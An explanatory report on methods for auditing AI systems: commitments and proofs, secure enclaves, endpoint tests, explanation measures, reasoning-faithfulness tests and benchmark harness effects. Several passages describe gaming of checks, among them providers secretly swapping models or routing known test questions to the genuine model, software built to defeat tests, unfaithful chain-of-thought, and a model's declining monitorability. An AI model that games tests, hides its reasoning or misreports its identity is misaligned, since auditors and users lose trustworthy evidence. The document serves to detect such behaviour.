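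Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that level 1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000, level 2 $1 million or more, and levels 3 and 4 several million dollars a year. The home-care vendor could hardly afford that. The assessor can still state in the certificate what she saw and what she took on trust. If the vendor refuses access without a good reason, she can count the refusal against it, as Brundage and colleagues advise.

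### Sealing the software with cryptography

A one-off test gives little evidence about a release the assessor never saw. A vendor might swap releases to pass a test or forget to mention an update, and configuration drift can change a system while its model stays the same. For the home-care ranking, the assessor can detect these changes with her sealed copy of the release. But a vendor may refuse to provide one, as developers of closed language models usually do.

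Kroll and colleagues describe a way to manage without one, using two tools from cryptography. In the invented city it would work like this:

1. Before the January release goes live, the vendor computes a commitment from its file. This is a short string that works like a sealed envelope, and it comes with a secret opening key. The vendor publishes the string on a known date. Nobody can work out the software from the string, and the vendor cannot find a different file that fits it.
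2. For each applicant, the vendor makes a commitment to her file and another to her score.
3. The vendor computes a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces other people that a statement is true without revealing the secrets behind it. Call the software *f*, the applicant's file *x* and her score *y*. The proof shows that *f*(*x*) = *y* for the three things sealed in the envelopes.
4. Anyone can check the proof, and can check that every applicant's proof refers to the same sealed software.
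5. If an applicant goes to court, the judge can order the vendor to open the envelopes.

If the vendor also proves the scores on the assessor's 1,000 test files against the same commitment, the assessor knows that the tested and live software are identical, without having seen either.

If the software makes random choices, for instance to break ties, a dishonest vendor could try many random numbers and keep the set that favours a friend. Kroll and colleagues propose that the software derive all its random choices from one recorded starting number, the seed, which the vendor does not control. The seed could come from a public draw.

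The proof doesn't show that the sealed file records the applicant's income correctly, though she could check that herself if the vendor gave her the key to her own file. It also doesn't show that the software behaves the same way outside the test. Volkswagen designed its engine software to defeat emissions tests, and because the cars on the road ran the same software as the cars under test, a proof that the two were identical would have held. The proof also doesn't show that the rule is a good one. Kroll and colleagues say that software can match a specification that is unlawful or bad policy.

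These proofs take a lot of computation for language models. Proving the whole training process would take too much, so *zkLLMPoT* (2026), from Peking University, proves only how the finished model scores. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test texts, so the developer can't adjust the model to suit them. Computing a proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds at 13 billion, while checking it took under half a second. These timings are for texts of 512 tokens (words or parts of words) and include only the operations that the benchmark covered. If each text needed its own proof, 1,000 texts would take about 36 hours at 131 seconds each. The largest Llama 3.1, an open model from 2024, has 405 billion parameters, about 31 times as many as the 13-billion-parameter model.

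*NanoZK* (2026) is designed to prove individual answers. It proves each layer of the network separately and links the proofs with commitments. Together, these take up about 83 kilobytes for a 12-layer model. The method suits medical or legal decisions where people can wait minutes for a proof, but not live chat.

A busy service could commit to all its answers and then prove a random sample that the assessor picks. If the provider had secretly used another model for a tenth of the answers, a sample of 50 would miss every substitution only about 0.5 per cent of the time (0.9 to the power of 50).

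A valid proof that the committed model produced a score does not show that the score measures the property being certified. For example, Desai and colleagues found that scores on BBQ, a bias test, tracked reasoning more closely than they tracked other tests of bias. A developer could therefore prove its model's accuracy on BBQ without showing how biased the model is.

### Running the audit inside secure hardware

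Secure enclaves replace most of the mathematics with trust in a chip. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol in which the enclave starts from a published software image, and the chip signs a record of that image with a key that nobody can extract. The developer and the auditor check the signature. The developer then uploads the encrypted model and the auditor uploads the encrypted test, so neither sees the other's secrets. The enclave runs the test and publishes the result with a signed statement, called an attestation, that links the result to fingerprints of the model and the test. Later, users can connect to an enclave that loads only a model with the matching fingerprint, and each answer comes with its own attestation.

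An audit run in a chip's secure enclave shows that a particular model got a particular score on a particular test. Users can check that the same model is now answering them only if the provider also serves it from an enclave, which costs far more than testing it in one. Both guarantees fail if somebody breaks the chip or its maker is dishonest. Running the audit on several makers' chips lets people choose which maker to trust, but then breaking any one of the enclaves is enough to expose the model.

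Schnabl and colleagues tried the protocol on Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters, using 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. Running the model in the enclave cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on an ordinary graphics processor. The enclave produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on the graphics processor. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times is lower because it compares the graphics processor with an ordinary processor running no enclave. Most of the extra cost came from running without a graphics processor. Schnabl and colleagues think enclaves on graphics processors could cut the overhead to about five times, but they did not measure this.

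The enclave also had too little memory for the full model, so the researchers compressed it by storing its weights less precisely. The compressed model scored 51.4 per cent on MMLU, a broad exam, while the full-precision model scored 58.9 per cent on the graphics processor. Some of that gap may be because the compressed model could only handle shorter texts. The protocol can attest that one model is a compressed version of the other, but the certificate would still report the score of the compressed model, which users may never use.

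Brundage and colleagues mention a trial closer to a real audit, in which the AI company Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute used enclaves on Nvidia's H100 graphics processors. The trial covered only small models that were not in production.

### Comparing the outputs of two endpoints

Cryptographic proofs and enclaves both need the provider's help. Without it, an assessor can still compare text from the provider's endpoint (the address that serves the model) with text from a trusted copy. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, treat this comparison as a statistical test. The test starts by assuming that the endpoint gives every possible answer *y* to every prompt *x* with the same probability as the advertised model, and the assessor looks for evidence against this assumption.

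Cai and colleagues found several obvious methods of checking which model a provider is running to be weak. In earlier work, trained classifiers told different models apart about 98 per cent of the time, but they did no better than guessing when comparing a model with its compressed version. Asking the model what it is reveals its family at best, and a hidden instruction can make it give a false answer. A dishonest provider can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model. The probabilities the model assigns to each word give stronger evidence, but four of the eleven providers that Cai and colleagues listed in March 2025 did not disclose them.

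*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) ranks each answer from the endpoint among answers from a trusted copy. If the models match, the ranks should spread evenly. But honest providers differ too, for instance in temperature, the setting that controls how random the answers are. *API-TAIL* (2026), a preprint from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to allow for that. It scores how surprising each answer is to the claimed model:

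*z* = Σ(*s* − *H*) / √Σσ²

Here *s* is the surprise at each token (minus the logarithm of its probability), *H* is the expected surprise under the model's distribution, σ² is the variance of that surprise, and the sums run over the answer. The test picks the temperature that brings the total of the *z* scores closest to zero, to correct for differences that affect all the answers together. It then counts the answers that still score above 3 and flags the endpoint if there are more than honest settings would normally produce.

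The company tried this on 26 endpoints that it judged honest, serving Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B. The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9 per cent for each endpoint. It then simulated cheating by replacing a tenth of the answers with another model's. With 200 requests, the test caught this at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. The company also calibrated adapted versions of the rank test and an older method for the same range of honest settings. They caught none of the simulated cheating in the set-ups where it compared them. An audit cost less than $0.16 in fees and took two to eight minutes on a graphics processor.

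The test often missed the previous Qwen release when it was used as a substitute and served from its developer's own platform under ordinary user settings. It never detected the substitute when that model supplied a tenth of the answers, and detected it only 7 per cent of the time when it supplied a quarter. When another host served the same release, the test detected it 69 per cent of the time at a tenth of the answers. A clean result is therefore weak evidence that the endpoint serves the right model.

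The test also needs the claimed model's weights, so outsiders can run it only on open models. It would pass some of the changes that make up configuration drift, because it treats default instructions and moderate compression as honest choices. Brundage and colleagues say there has been little research on whether outsiders can reliably detect a changed instruction or filter from the outputs. If a certificate covers those settings, the assessor will have to inspect them directly.

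## Measuring intelligibility

Once the assessor has the right copy of the software, they can start on the city's first claim, which is about whether people understand the ranking. That depends on who they are and what they need to do, so a single explanation is unlikely to suit them all. A caseworker has a few minutes to check a low rank, a refused applicant may spend a whole weekend on her own case, and the vendor's engineer wants to know how the software treats everybody.

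In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) hypothesize, but do not test, that what people need from an explanation depends on their expertise, the time they have, and whether they want to understand one decision or the whole system. They also argue that some software needs no explanation, either because its mistakes do little harm or because long use has shown that it works, as with sorting letters by postcode. Explanations help most when nobody can fully specify what the system should do, because people can then check its reasons against considerations the specification left out. For example, if a home-care form has no field for how much care a husband already provides, a caseworker who sees the software's reasons might notice that his care was not considered.

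### Tests with and without people

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort tests of intelligibility by how close they come to real use:

- **Real users on the real task.** Caseworkers handle applications with the explanation screen, and the assessor counts how many of the software's mistakes they catch. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the result with how well people do when other people write the explanations.
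- **People on a simplified task.** Members of the public can take part, which makes these tests cheaper. In forward simulation, participants see an input and an explanation and predict the system's output. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the output, and work out which change to the input would alter it or what a given change would do.
- **No people.** A program computes a score, such as the length of the explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim think this works best once experiments with people have shown that the score is a good proxy for understanding.

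The city's quiz tests real caseworkers, but predicting how a changed file would move an applicant isn't part of their job. High marks would show that they can predict what the software will do. Only a test on real casework can show whether they would also catch more of its mistakes.

### Four measures and their formulas

Many explanation methods build a simple model that imitates the system. One well-known method, LIME, makes many small changes to an input, records the system's outputs and fits a weighted sum to them. The weights are the explanation, for instance "lives alone: +0.3". In the table, which shows invented results, *f* is the system, *g* is the simple model and *x* is one of *n* files.

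| Measure | Formula | Result for the home-care ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity: how often the simple model agrees with the system | Files where *g*(*x*) = *f*(*x*), divided by *n* | Five simple rules agree with the software on 940 of 1,000 files about who is in the top tenth: 94% |
| Stability: how much of the explanation survives a trivial change to the file | Factors on both lists, divided by factors on either list | Changing an applicant's age from 81 to 82 replaces one of the five factors listed: 4/6 = 0.67 |
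| Size, or sparsity | Number of factors with a weight other than zero | 5 |
| Gain in forward simulation | Share of correct predictions with explanations, minus the share without | 74% − 62% = 12 points |

A rule that puts nobody in the top tenth would have a fidelity of 90 per cent, so 94 per cent is only four points better. If the 60 disagreements split evenly between people wrongly included and people wrongly left out, the five rules miss 30 of the 100 applicants in the top tenth. The assessor should therefore report fidelity for those 100 separately. Even perfect agreement wouldn't show that the rules and the software work the same way, because they could reach the same answers from different fields.

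A useless explanation can satisfy stability and size even more easily. A screen that showed every applicant the same single factor would be perfectly stable and as short as possible. Size is also hard to compare across types of explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim ask how to compare a model that uses few features (input fields) with one that uses few prototypes (typical past cases).

Of the four, only the gain involves people. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) points out that it can be negative, which means that the explanations misled them. The gain can also be too high. For example, a LIME explanation usually includes the system's predicted output, so anyone who sees one for a test item can read off the answer.

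### What happened when people took the tests

Hase and Bansal (2020) designed the forward test in *Evaluating Explainable AI* to avoid that problem. They recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The students studied 16 examples with the model's predictions, then predicted its output for new items. They then studied the same examples with explanations added and repeated their predictions for the new items, which never came with explanations. The model was wrong on half of the new items, so students gained no advantage by giving the true answer instead of the model's.

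Hase and Bansal tested whether five explanation methods helped students predict a model's output on film reviews and on a table of personal records, where the model predicted whether someone earned over $50,000. On the table, LIME raised students' accuracy by 11.25 points (±8.83 at 95 per cent confidence) from a baseline of about 71 per cent, in forward and counterfactual tests combined. No other method clearly improved the combined results on either data set. A prototype-based method raised accuracy by 9.53 points in counterfactual tests but did not help in forward ones. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that students who rated an explanation highly predicted the model any better.

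The evidence for LIME is weak. Hase and Bansal made 20 overlapping comparisons at the usual 5 per cent significance level, so about one would be expected to look significant by chance even if no method helped. The students also saw everything twice, so practice could explain part of any improvement, though most methods produced little.

A program can stand in for human participants. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains one model to predict another's answers with explanations and a second to do so without them, then takes the difference in accuracy as the gain. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) compared such a program with Hase and Bansal's students. After 16 training examples, the program scored 94.2 per cent with LIME and 82.3 per cent without any explanation, while the students had scored 81.9 and 70.7 per cent.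 The gains were nearly identical, but the program was over 11 points more accurate in both conditions. The vendor could use such a program to discard bad explanation screens cheaply, but would still need to test caseworkers to support a claim about them.

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people understand a system better when explanations reflect its reasoning more accurately. Researchers often assume this when they use computed scores instead of experiments with people. The assumption is hard to check on a real system because nobody knows the correct explanation, so Baer and colleagues invented both the data and the AI.

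Baer and colleagues showed wavy curves to 200 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree. A simulated AI put a curve in class A if it had a peak in one particular region and in class B if it had a valley there. Random peaks and valleys elsewhere made the region hard to find by eye. A coloured overlay, like the ones real explanation methods produce, marked the region but not the class. The researchers shifted the overlay so that it covered 100, 85, 70 or 55 per cent of the region, depending on the participant's group. Each participant made 20 practice predictions of the class with feedback, then 20 test predictions without feedback, where guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

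| Overlap with the right region | Average accuracy | Participants who could name the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy fell by 14.6 points between 100 and 70 per cent overlap. It hardly changed between 70 and 55 per cent, and the researchers could rule out a further fall of 10 points or more. The comparison between 100 and 85 per cent was inconclusive, so the study doesn't show whether a small improvement in an explanation's accuracy helps users.

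Perfect explanations did not ensure understanding either. In the group that saw them, 23 of 51 people predicted at least 80 per cent of the test items correctly, while many others stayed near chance. Of the 23, nine described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI was looking for, and two reported no pattern. People also judged their own understanding poorly. In the group that saw the worst explanations, 37 per cent agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although the group's predictions were barely better than chance.

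The task was artificial, with one simple rule, and Baer and colleagues deliberately made prior knowledge useless. Caseworkers have plenty of prior knowledge, which might help them understand an explanation or lead them to predict their own decision instead of the system's. Every group saw explanations, so the study didn't measure how much better they are than no explanation. Still, it gives an assessor reason to refuse a fidelity score or a satisfaction survey as proof that people understand a system.

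### Why a gain of 12 points doesn't prove a gain of 10

Suppose the home-care vendor claims that its explanation screen raises the accuracy of caseworkers' predictions by at least 10 percentage points. The assessor randomly assigns 16 caseworkers to two groups of eight, and each caseworker makes predictions for 25 files. The group without the screen gets 124 of its 200 predictions right (62 per cent), and the group with the screen gets 148 right (74 per cent).

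If the predictions are independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.62 × 0.38 / 200 + 0.74 × 0.26 / 200) ≈ 0.046, or 4.6 points.

The 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of 12, so it runs from about 3 to 21 points. The whole interval is above zero, which is good evidence that the screen helps. But the vendor promised a gain of at least 10 points, and the result would also fit a true gain of 4 or 8. The lower end of the interval would have to reach 10 to support the vendor's claim, which would take about 4,100 independent predictions in each group if the percentages stayed the same.

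The predictions probably aren't independent, because a caseworker who has misunderstood the screen will get many files wrong for the same reason. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the variance by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of predictions per person and *ρ* is how alike one person's results are, from 0 to 1. With 25 files each and a modest *ρ* of 0.1, the variance is 3.4 times as large and the interval runs from about −5 to 29 points. This includes zero, so the trial no longer shows that the screen helps. Difficult files that every caseworker sees cause the same problem. Hase and Bansal accounted for both by repeatedly resampling their students and test items to calculate the margins of error.

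Adding caseworkers would help more than giving each caseworker more files. The vendor has another problem, because the group with the screen got 74 per cent correct and the city asked for at least 80.

### When an irrelevant feature gets a large weight

Explanation screens often list the features that mattered most, and a vendor might want a certificate based on such a list. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) argue that the lists popular methods produce can't support the conclusions people draw from them.

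In the simplest example, a system has to predict *Y* from two features, *X*₁ and *X*₂. *X*₂ has no connection with *Y*, while *X*₁ = *Y* − *X*₂ contains *Y* mixed with noise from *X*₂. The best prediction is *X*₁ + *X*₂, because the noise cancels and leaves exactly *Y*. So *X*₂ gets as much weight as *X*₁, even though *X*₂ alone is no help in predicting *Y*. Statisticians call a feature like *X*₂ a suppressor variable.

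The same thing could happen in the invented city. Suppose one nurse visits applicants in the north and another those in the south, and both score how much difficulty people have with daily tasks. The two districts are equally needy, but the northern nurse is stricter and marks everyone two points lower, so a northerner gets a 5 when a southerner with the same difficulties gets a 7. The software learns to add two points for northern postcodes, so both applicants count as 7. The explanation screen shows "northern district: +2", and a refused southerner concludes that the software favours the north.

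The weight on an irrelevant feature can even exceed the weight on a useful one. In a second example from Haufe and colleagues, both features contain noise, but only *X*₁ contains information about *Y*. In the best linear model, the weight on *X*₂ divided by the weight on *X*₁ is −*c* × *s*₁/*s*₂, where *c* is the correlation between the noise in the two features, and *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the standard deviations of the noise in each. If *c* is 0.8 and *s*₁ is twice *s*₂, *X*₂ gets 1.6 times the weight of *X*₁, with the opposite sign.

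LIME gives importance to suppressors, and so does SHAP, another popular method, which divides the credit for a prediction among the features. The weights of a simple linear model have the same problem, even though anyone can read them. The usual check on an explanation, which is to remove a supposedly important feature and see whether the system's accuracy drops, doesn't catch this. Without the postcode, the ranking can't correct for the strict nurse, so accuracy drops and the explanation appears to be right.

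A certifier could easily punish the vendor for doing the right thing. In the earlier postcode test, a northerner given a southern postcode loses two points and drops down the list. The test correctly shows that the software uses the postcode, which disproves any claim that address plays no part. But if the vendor responded by deleting the field, every northerner would be two points worse off because of the nurse.

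Advice to applicants can go wrong in the same way. Telling a southern applicant "You would have got a place if you lived in the north" could mislead her, even if it is true of the calculation. If she moved, the stricter nurse would mark her down by two points and the software would add them back, so her final score would not change.

Importance scores are still useful to a developer who wants to remove fields that the software ignores, because most of these methods try to find out which fields it uses. But the fact that the software uses a field does not show that the field indicates need or that the software favours particular people. A certificate based on feature importance should state only which fields the software uses.

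Haufe and colleagues want researchers to define the problem before they design the method. They propose six steps:

1. Find out what the people concerned need to know.
2. Turn that need into a formal problem with requirements.
3. Design a method that solves it.
4. Analyse mathematically whether the method meets the requirements.
5. Test it on data for which the correct explanation is known.
6. Improve other qualities, such as robustness.

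One possible requirement is that a method should assign importance to a feature only if the feature is statistically associated with the outcome. To apply this to the ranking, the assessor could create artificial files in which the district affects only the nurse's marking, then reject any method that presents the district as a sign of need. The Pattern method, which relates a linear model to each feature separately, gives suppressors no importance in both examples above.

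The six steps are still a proposal. Passing the association test is necessary but not sufficient for the purposes Haufe and colleagues discuss, because a feature can be associated with high care costs without causing them. Artificial files can't reproduce everything about real ones. Answering some questions, such as what an applicant could change to get a different result, may require causal knowledge that the city doesn't have.

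### Whether stated reasoning is the real reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, or "chain of thought", before they answer. This reasoning may not explain the answer, because the model could have reached it in some other way. Researchers call stated reasoning faithful if it reflects what produced the answer.

One test of whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful uses hints. The researcher asks a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably influenced it, and faithful reasoning should mention the hint. The score is the percentage of these switches in which the reasoning mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites 2025 results from Chen and colleagues, who found rates of only 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1.

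Young ran the test on 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The rates ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. Users often see only the final answer, so they would miss most of these mentions.

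The score depends heavily on details that a certificate could easily leave out, such as the method of classifying the reasoning and the type of hint. In earlier work, Young used three methods to classify the reasoning in the same 10,276 cases and got overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. In another study that Young cites, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned 94.6 per cent of harmful hints and under 2 per cent of helpful ones. Even a perfect score would cover only the kinds of influence that the tester thought to plant.

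Other tests interfere with the reasoning itself. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) lists four from Lanham and colleagues:

- Ask for the answer without any reasoning. If it stays the same, the reasoning may have been unnecessary.
- Insert a mistake. If the model relies on the reasoning, the answer should often change.
- Reword the reasoning but keep its meaning. The answer should stay the same.
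- Replace the reasoning with meaningless filler. If the answer survives, the content wasn't needed.

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tests a model's reasoning by removing each sentence in turn, trying each one alone and shuffling their order, at a cost of one or two dollars per model and task. Among 16 leading models, the general-purpose ones, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, scored below 18 per cent on necessity, the test that removes sentences. The paper calls such reasoning "decorative". Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model trained to reason, scored 54 per cent on mathematics problems.

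"Decorative" may be too harsh a word. One of the tasks was to judge whether a film review is positive, which a good model can do without any reasoning. A model can also often work out a missing step from the steps around it. A low score shows that the answer didn't depend on a particular sentence, but not that the sentence was false. The hint test checks for the opposite fault, an influence that the text leaves out, so a model could do well on one test and badly on the other.

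Unfaithful reasoning can still help someone watch for bad behaviour. Researchers call this property monitorability, and it is weaker than faithfulness. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

### Benchmarks for tools that read activations

An assessor with white-box access can study a model's activations instead of relying on what it writes. In activation patching, she runs the model on a normal input and on a corrupted one that makes it fail, then copies one component's activations from the normal run into the corrupted run. If this restores the right answer, the component probably helps to produce it. Components that perform a task together form a circuit. Researchers also use such tools to look for hidden objectives.

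These tools need testing as well, because a convincing explanation of a circuit may be wrong. *Interpretability as Alignment* (Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) discusses MIB, a benchmark that scores how well different methods locate circuits. According to the paper, attribution methods, which estimate how much each component contributed, often locate circuits better than features from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network meant to separate a model's tangled activations into parts that people can name.

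Sparse autoencoders are also inconsistent. Retraining one can produce different features, so two assessors could examine the same model and describe different contents. Sengupta and colleagues cite work suggesting that several explanations of the same behaviour may be equally valid, in which case a certifier could not say which one the certificate should contain.

They still want certifiers and insurers to rely on this kind of evidence, and argue that developers should build models that are easier to inspect. That may be sensible for future models, but they acknowledge that activation patching doesn't yet scale to the largest current ones and that the field lacks standard benchmarks for the quality of explanations. A good benchmark result is a reason to prefer one tool over another, but it doesn't establish that the tool's explanation of a different, much larger model is correct.

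### Grades instead of a score

IEEE 7001, a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, avoids a single number for transparency. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, describe the draft, which grades a system from 0 to 5 for each of five groups: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. This is the simplified version for robots, for two of the groups:

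| Level | Users get | Accident investigators get |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A recording of what happened around the robot |
| 2 | An interactive version of the manual | A time-stamped log of sensor readings, commands and movements |
| 3 | A function that answers "why did you just do that?" | A log in a standard format that includes major decisions |
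| 4 | A function that answers "what would you do if…?" | The reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools for visualising the log |

Each level for investigators includes the ones below it. This is not true of the users' levels, so a robot could have an interactive guide but no ordinary manual. Winfield and colleagues apply the levels to an imaginary teddy bear that talks and recognises faces. It reaches levels 1 and 2 for users, level 1 for the public because it announces that it is a robot, and level 2 for each of the other groups.

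To comply with the draft, a system only has to reach level 1 for one group, so Winfield and colleagues consider it misleading to call a system "compliant" without listing its levels. They want an ethical risk assessment to determine which levels a system needs, and see value in making designers justify any levels they leave out.

This approach addresses the question "intelligible to whom?" better than a single score does, and an assessor can apply it without recruiting participants because she only has to check whether the required feature is there. But this means a system could earn a high grade with an explanation that nobody understands. The draft defines transparency as honest information in a form meaningful to the person receiving it, yet a "why?" button could satisfy level 3 while showing "northern district: +2" to a southerner who can't make sense of it. Winfield and colleagues also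 cite evidence that explanations can make people too confident in a model.

The draft has no separate group for people a system makes decisions about, so the city would have to add one for applicants. The city could require level 4 for caseworkers, a function that shows how an applicant's rank would change if, say, she lived alone. The quiz would then test whether caseworkers who have used that function can predict the ranking without it.

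## Measuring adaptability

The city's adaptability claim covers one event, a doubling of the share of applicants who have just left hospital. It therefore concerns only robustness, which means maintaining performance when the inputs change. People also use "adaptable" for at least two other abilities: learning efficiency, which means picking up a new task from little experience, and correctability, which means that operators can fix a fault without causing new ones.

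A system can be good at one of these and bad at another. If the city replaced its software with a paper form that gave three points for living alone and two for a recent fall, the form might work about as well in a harsh winter as in a mild one. A manager could change the points in a minute, but the form would never learn from new cases. Software that retrains itself every night on caseworkers' decisions might learn quickly, but it might also go wrong after a week of unusual applications, and newer data could outweigh a manager's correction within days.

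### When the inputs change

A distribution shift is a difference between the data that developers used to build and test a system and the data it receives in use. If *x* is an applicant's file and *y* is the cost of her care, the probability of seeing both together is P(*x*) × P(*y* | *x*), where P(*x*) is how common such a file is and P(*y* | *x*) is how likely that cost is for someone with such a file. Either factor can change. If hospitals start discharging people earlier, more files will mention a recent stay, but the cost for any given file may stay the same. If the city starts paying for help at night, the cost for the same file rises, and software that was accurate before the change now underestimates it.

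The usual way to test a predictive model is to shuffle all the files and keep some of them out of training. The test files then come from the same districts and months as the training files, so the test contains almost no shift. An assessor can get a harder test by keeping out whole categories:

- **Places.** The vendor trains on every district except one, tests on that one, and repeats this for each district.
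- **Periods.** It trains on files up to December and tests on files from January to March.
- **Groups.** It leaves out, say, everyone who applied through an interpreter, and tests on them.

The vendor can't remove a district's data from a finished model, so it has to train new copies without that data. Tests on these copies evaluate the vendor's training method, not the release that caseworkers use. To test the release itself, the assessor needs files that the vendor never trained on, and files created after training are the safest choice.

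The city's claim is easier to meet than it looks. Suppose the predictions miss by an average of $3,000 for people just out of hospital and $2,000 for everyone else. When hospital leavers make up 20 per cent of applicants, the average error is $2,200. At 40 per cent it is $2,400, a rise of 9.1 per cent, so the software passes because the claim allows 10 per cent. The average error was 50 per cent larger for hospital leavers in both cases, and the test changed only their share of applicants.

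Worst-group performance, the score of whichever named group does worst, would show this, but it can mislead when groups are small. If software finds exactly 80 per cent of high-need people in every group in the long run, and it is tested on 20 groups of 25 applicants, the lowest score will be around 65 per cent by chance. The claim should therefore name the groups in advance and set a minimum size for each, or the vendor may fail because of chance variation. But it would also be a mistake to merge groups until the differences between them disappear.

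### Learning from little experience

A learning curve plots performance against experience, such as labelled cases (files with the right answer attached) or attempts at a task. It shows where the system starts, how many cases it needs to reach a target, and where it stops improving. A single test at the end misses most of this. Two systems might both find 76 per cent of high-need applicants after 500 new cases, but the city would much prefer one that reached 74 per cent after the first 100 to one that was still at 61 per cent after 400.

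A system can also score high because it has already trained on similar tasks, so it starts near the top of the curve without learning anything during the test. The ARC-AGI benchmarks are designed to exclude this. They are based on a view of intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, which *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes as how efficiently a system acquires skill on tasks it was not prepared for.

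The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the latest version, which consists of small games on a grid of coloured cells. Players get no instructions and have to work out the rules and the goal. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered a game for inclusion only if at least two of them completed it at first sight.

The score depends on how many actions the AI takes compared with people. An action is a move in the game, so the AI can reason for as long as it likes between moves. If *h* is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed a level, and *a* is the AI's number, then

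level score = (*h*/*a*)²

with *h*/*a* capped at 1.15, so that one lucky shortcut cannot distort the total. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the fifth has five times the weight of the first. The score for the game also cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed.

As an invented example, take a game whose five levels each need ten actions from a person. An AI completes the first four in 10, 20, 20 and 40 actions. Its level scores are 1, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.0625, so its score for the game is

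(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.0625) / 15 ≈ 17 per cent.

If it had completed the same four levels as efficiently as the person, it would have scored 67 per cent. The squaring is a harsh choice, because a system that takes twice as many actions as a person gets a quarter of the credit.

Keeping the test games secret is no longer enough to rule out preparation. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 on an earlier ARC benchmark, the model's reasoning used the benchmark's number code for colours, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark. The foundation takes this as strong evidence that the model's training included a lot of ARC data. A developer can also generate huge numbers of similar tasks and train a model on them. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation keeps 110 of the 135 games private and deliberately makes them unlike the public ones. An assessor who writes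 test files for the home-care software has the same problem if the vendor can guess what the files will look like.

### One model, two scores

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 and also 99.9 per cent. The difference was mostly in the harness, the software around a model that shows it the game, stores its memory and passes on its moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses on the semi-private games, which the foundation uses to test commercial models. These are four of the six reasoning settings:

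| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline figures also come from different reasoning settings. The gap between the harnesses is 35.9 points at the maximum setting and 45.1 points at the high setting.

With the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long conversations. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published by OpenAI in July, had already criticised the official harness for discarding the model's private reasoning after every move and dropping the oldest messages once a conversation passed 175,000 characters. On the public games, an earlier model, GPT-5.6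 Sol, scored 13.3 per cent under those conditions and 38.3 per cent after OpenAI changed both settings. OpenAI has an interest in the higher number, but ARC Prize's own results in September also suggest that these changes raise scores.

ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies' models on equal terms, and the Provider Adapter to see what a model can do with its maker's own memory features. A buyer needs the result for the harness they will run. If a vendor builds an agent on GPT-6 Astra with the memory features off, the 99.9 per cent score is irrelevant to its customers.

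Comparisons between systems can also mislead when the scores come from different harnesses. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including the outlet's own launch coverage, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent, which is still far higher than Sol's score.

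A harness can also contain human knowledge of the task. The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tested them on the whole public set. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that a specially built harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game but left it at 0 on another game. The researchers' work may account for much of what looked like learning in the first game.

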